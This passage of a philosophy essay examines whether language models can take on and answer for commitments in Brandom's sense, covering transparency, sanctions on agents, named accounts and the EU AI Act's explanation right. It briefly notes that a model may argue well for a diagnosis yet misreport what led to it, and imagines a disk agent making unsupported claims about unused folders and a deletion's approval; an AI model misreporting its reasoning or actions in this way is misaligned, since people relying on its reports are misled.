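In 2021 the philosophers Bert Heinrichs and Sebastian Knell asked whether AI systems had entered the space of reasons as aliens. They considered systems that recommend books, play Go or look for skin cancer in photographs. People rely on what these systems seem to claim, but cannot question them about it. If a website just displays the title of a novel, a reader cannot discuss the recommendation with it as she could with a bookseller. Heinrichs and Knell concluded that such systems could not take on commitments and were therefore sophisticated tools.

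This puts them close to Sparrow and Flenady about the machines of their day. They insisted, however, that future systems might take on commitments, and suggested that the space of reasons might have borderline cases. A language model can now discuss a novel at any length, so their contrast with the bookseller has largely disappeared. But they also warned that holding a conversation is different from exchanging reasons, since much of what people say is greetings and polite compliments.

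Heinrichs and Knell also worried that these systems are hard to understand. If nobody can check how a system reached a diagnosis, a doctor who relies on it cannot give her patient the reasons for it. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that the complexity of neural networks does not stop AI systems from being rational agents. He holds that any system able to take part in this exchange of reasons, which Brandom calls a game, has a place in the space of reasons. Human brains are also hard to understand, and a patient who asks her doctor for reasons wants to hear about test results rather than the activity of the doctor's nerve cells.

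Marchettoni thinks this should reopen the debate about transparency. If a system could defend its conclusions in conversation, users might have less need for engineers to explain its workings. Such a defense would help most with claims about the patient, which the doctor can check against the test results. It would help less with claims about how the system reached its diagnosis, since a model can give good arguments for a diagnosis and still misreport what led to it.

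Ryan Simonelli argued in 2026 that understanding does not require sentience. Brandom distinguishes sentience, the conscious awareness that animals have, from sapience, the ability to grasp and use concepts. If grasping a concept means mastering what follows from applying it, it is hard to see why that should require feeling. A model has never tasted wine, but it may know that wine that has turned to vinegar is no longer fit to serve with dinner. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, also find that Brandom's theory suits language models, partly because it does not base its explanation of meaning on how words represent things.

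Simonelli's position would counter the objection that a machine needs consciousness to understand anything, but it leaves open whether anyone can hold the machine to what it says. Sambrotta, who cites him, replies that models lack both sentience and the standing to take on commitments.

Researchers can test Marchettoni's condition by observing a model in conversation. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, took one short answer from Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and treated it as a set of commitments. He then pressed the model to use more morally loaded words, and told it to suppose that research had contradicted one of its optimistic premises. Claude remained coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it had trouble with the fifth step of the score because it did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing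 anything.

One answer from one model is little evidence. A larger test could list a model's commitments after each turn and check whether it still draws conclusions from claims it has withdrawn. It could also look for claims that the model drops without saying so. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, points out that a model's words may refer successfully even when its claims are false or unstable. A model that calls the folder unused in one reply and busy in the next, without new evidence or withdrawing the first claim, is referring to the right folder but failing to keep track of its commitments.

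### What Brandom says about computers

Both camps use Brandom's theory, but Brandom himself sees no barrier in principle. In his lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism* (2007), he endorsed Turing's test as a test of sapience. If nobody could tell something from a human speaker, however long and varied the conversation, he saw no point in denying that it was really talking. Sambrotta disagrees, holding that no output, however good, can show that a machine understands. Heinrichs and Knell also disagree with Brandom, and suspect that he reduces norms to the ways people reward and punish one another.

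In the same lecture, Brandom argued that the debate had focused too much on whether thinking is manipulating symbols. He preferred to ask whether the ability to talk can be built step by step from simpler abilities that don't themselves require talking. Long division can be built this way from multiplication and subtraction, which people can learn before they can divide. He called such questions empirical, though he also discussed arguments that the ability to talk can't be built this way.

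Asked about neural networks in a July 2018 interview in *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI* (Frápolli and Wischin, 2019), Brandom said he saw no reason in principle why computers could not use concepts, and that not being alive did not rule it out. He said they might join human practices, using words that people had already made meaningful. A group of computers might also give meaning to their own messages without human help, but he thought this much harder. Present models are candidates only for joining human practices, because they learned their words from human writing.

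He described computers as already "second-class members" of our community, since we use them to extend our senses and treat them as reporters. But he also said that the line between creatures that have sapience and those that lack it is sharp. To have sapience, creatures must distinguish what someone is committed to from what they are entitled to, and let both commitments and entitlements pass from claim to claim and from speaker to speaker. He thought no apes do this.

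Brandom thought the biggest technical obstacle was that new information can undermine a good inference. For example, the log supports the conclusion that nobody needs the folder, until someone mentions that the log stopped recording last year. He connected this with the frame problem, since a reasoner has to ignore countless other facts until they become relevant. In 2018 he did not know whether neural networks were suited to this. Models can now revise a conclusion when someone tells them that the log is faulty, though irrelevant details and mere pressure can also sway them. Experiments can therefore measure the problem, which looks more like a flaw in how models reason than a barrier to their answering for the reasons they give.

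### Machines or the people around them

In Brandom's theory, nobody can acquire a standing alone. Someone who thinks she is a good chess player has that standing only if people whose judgement of chess she respects recognise her as one. Commitments also depend on how people treat one another. So even a machine that argued perfectly might fail to be answerable simply because nobody treated it that way.

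Treating something as answerable is not enough to make it so. People in an office could blame a thermostat for a cold room, but the thermostat could neither defend its setting nor withdraw it. A participant has to be able to keep score, and that ability doesn't depend on how others treat it. Recognition also has to be mutual. Suppose the disk agent tells the colleague that she approved the deletion last week. If she would owe a human assistant an explanation, she has to decide whether she owes the agent one.

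Leighton asks in *Do LLMs Speak?* whether a model that answers "The capital of France is Paris" has said something, and treats this question as relative to a framework. That seems right for borderline cases, but people can also be wrong to refuse to recognize others as able to give reasons. American slave states punished enslaved people for crimes but barred them from testifying against white people. Enslaved people gave and demanded reasons among themselves throughout, so the courts' refusal to hear them did not show that they couldn't give reasons. A machine that dealt only with people would have no community of its own to provide such evidence.

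People could supply some of what machines lack. The office could sanction the disk agent by taking away its permission to delete files, or by no longer accepting its word about which folders are unused. Brandom's account needs consequences of this sort, a loss of standing or authority, and they do not have to hurt. But people also stop trusting a broken thermometer without holding it to account. The sanction would be closer to holding the agent to account if the agent could contest it with evidence, and if the prospect of it made the agent more careful. An experimenter could test whether it does by telling the agent in some trials that it will lose its permissions if it makes unsupported claims, and counting how often it checks a folder before calling it unused. Even if the agent checked more often, it might only be treating the warning as a cue to be careful.

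A saved record could carry the agent's claims and withdrawals from one job to the next. If colleagues could read it too, they would not have to rely on the agent to remember what it had withdrawn. The record would provide the memory needed to keep score, but the agent would still have to draw the right conclusions from it.

It is harder to settle who is committed. The same model may be running in a thousand offices, and it would be strange if a claim it made in one office bound it in all the others. An office could instead attach commitments to a named account, with its own record and permissions, and keep the account when it changed the model. Companies already work this way, since a firm is still bound by a promise after everyone who made it has left. But while a new model in the account could defend its predecessor's claims, it would have only the record as evidence of why its predecessor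 had acted. Firms also differ from such accounts because they can pay for mistakes with their own money, and they include people who mind losing it.

With all three in place, an agent could meet much of what Brandom asks of a participant, provided it kept score well enough. Sparrow and Flenady would still object, because a record and a named account would not make the agent capable of remorse. If they are right that asserting requires moral responsibility, the obstacle is the nature of machines themselves. If asserting requires only that a speaker can defend or withdraw a claim and bear the consequences within the practice, people could remove much of the obstacle by changing how they build and treat machines.

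European law currently requires people and organisations, not machines, to give reasons. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and lending. A person can demand an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that used the system, if such a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act originally applied this right from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the kinds that Article 86 covers. Because the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, an applicant like April probably cannot rely on it before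 then. Once she can, she will have to ask the employer for an explanation, even if the hiring system could give one.
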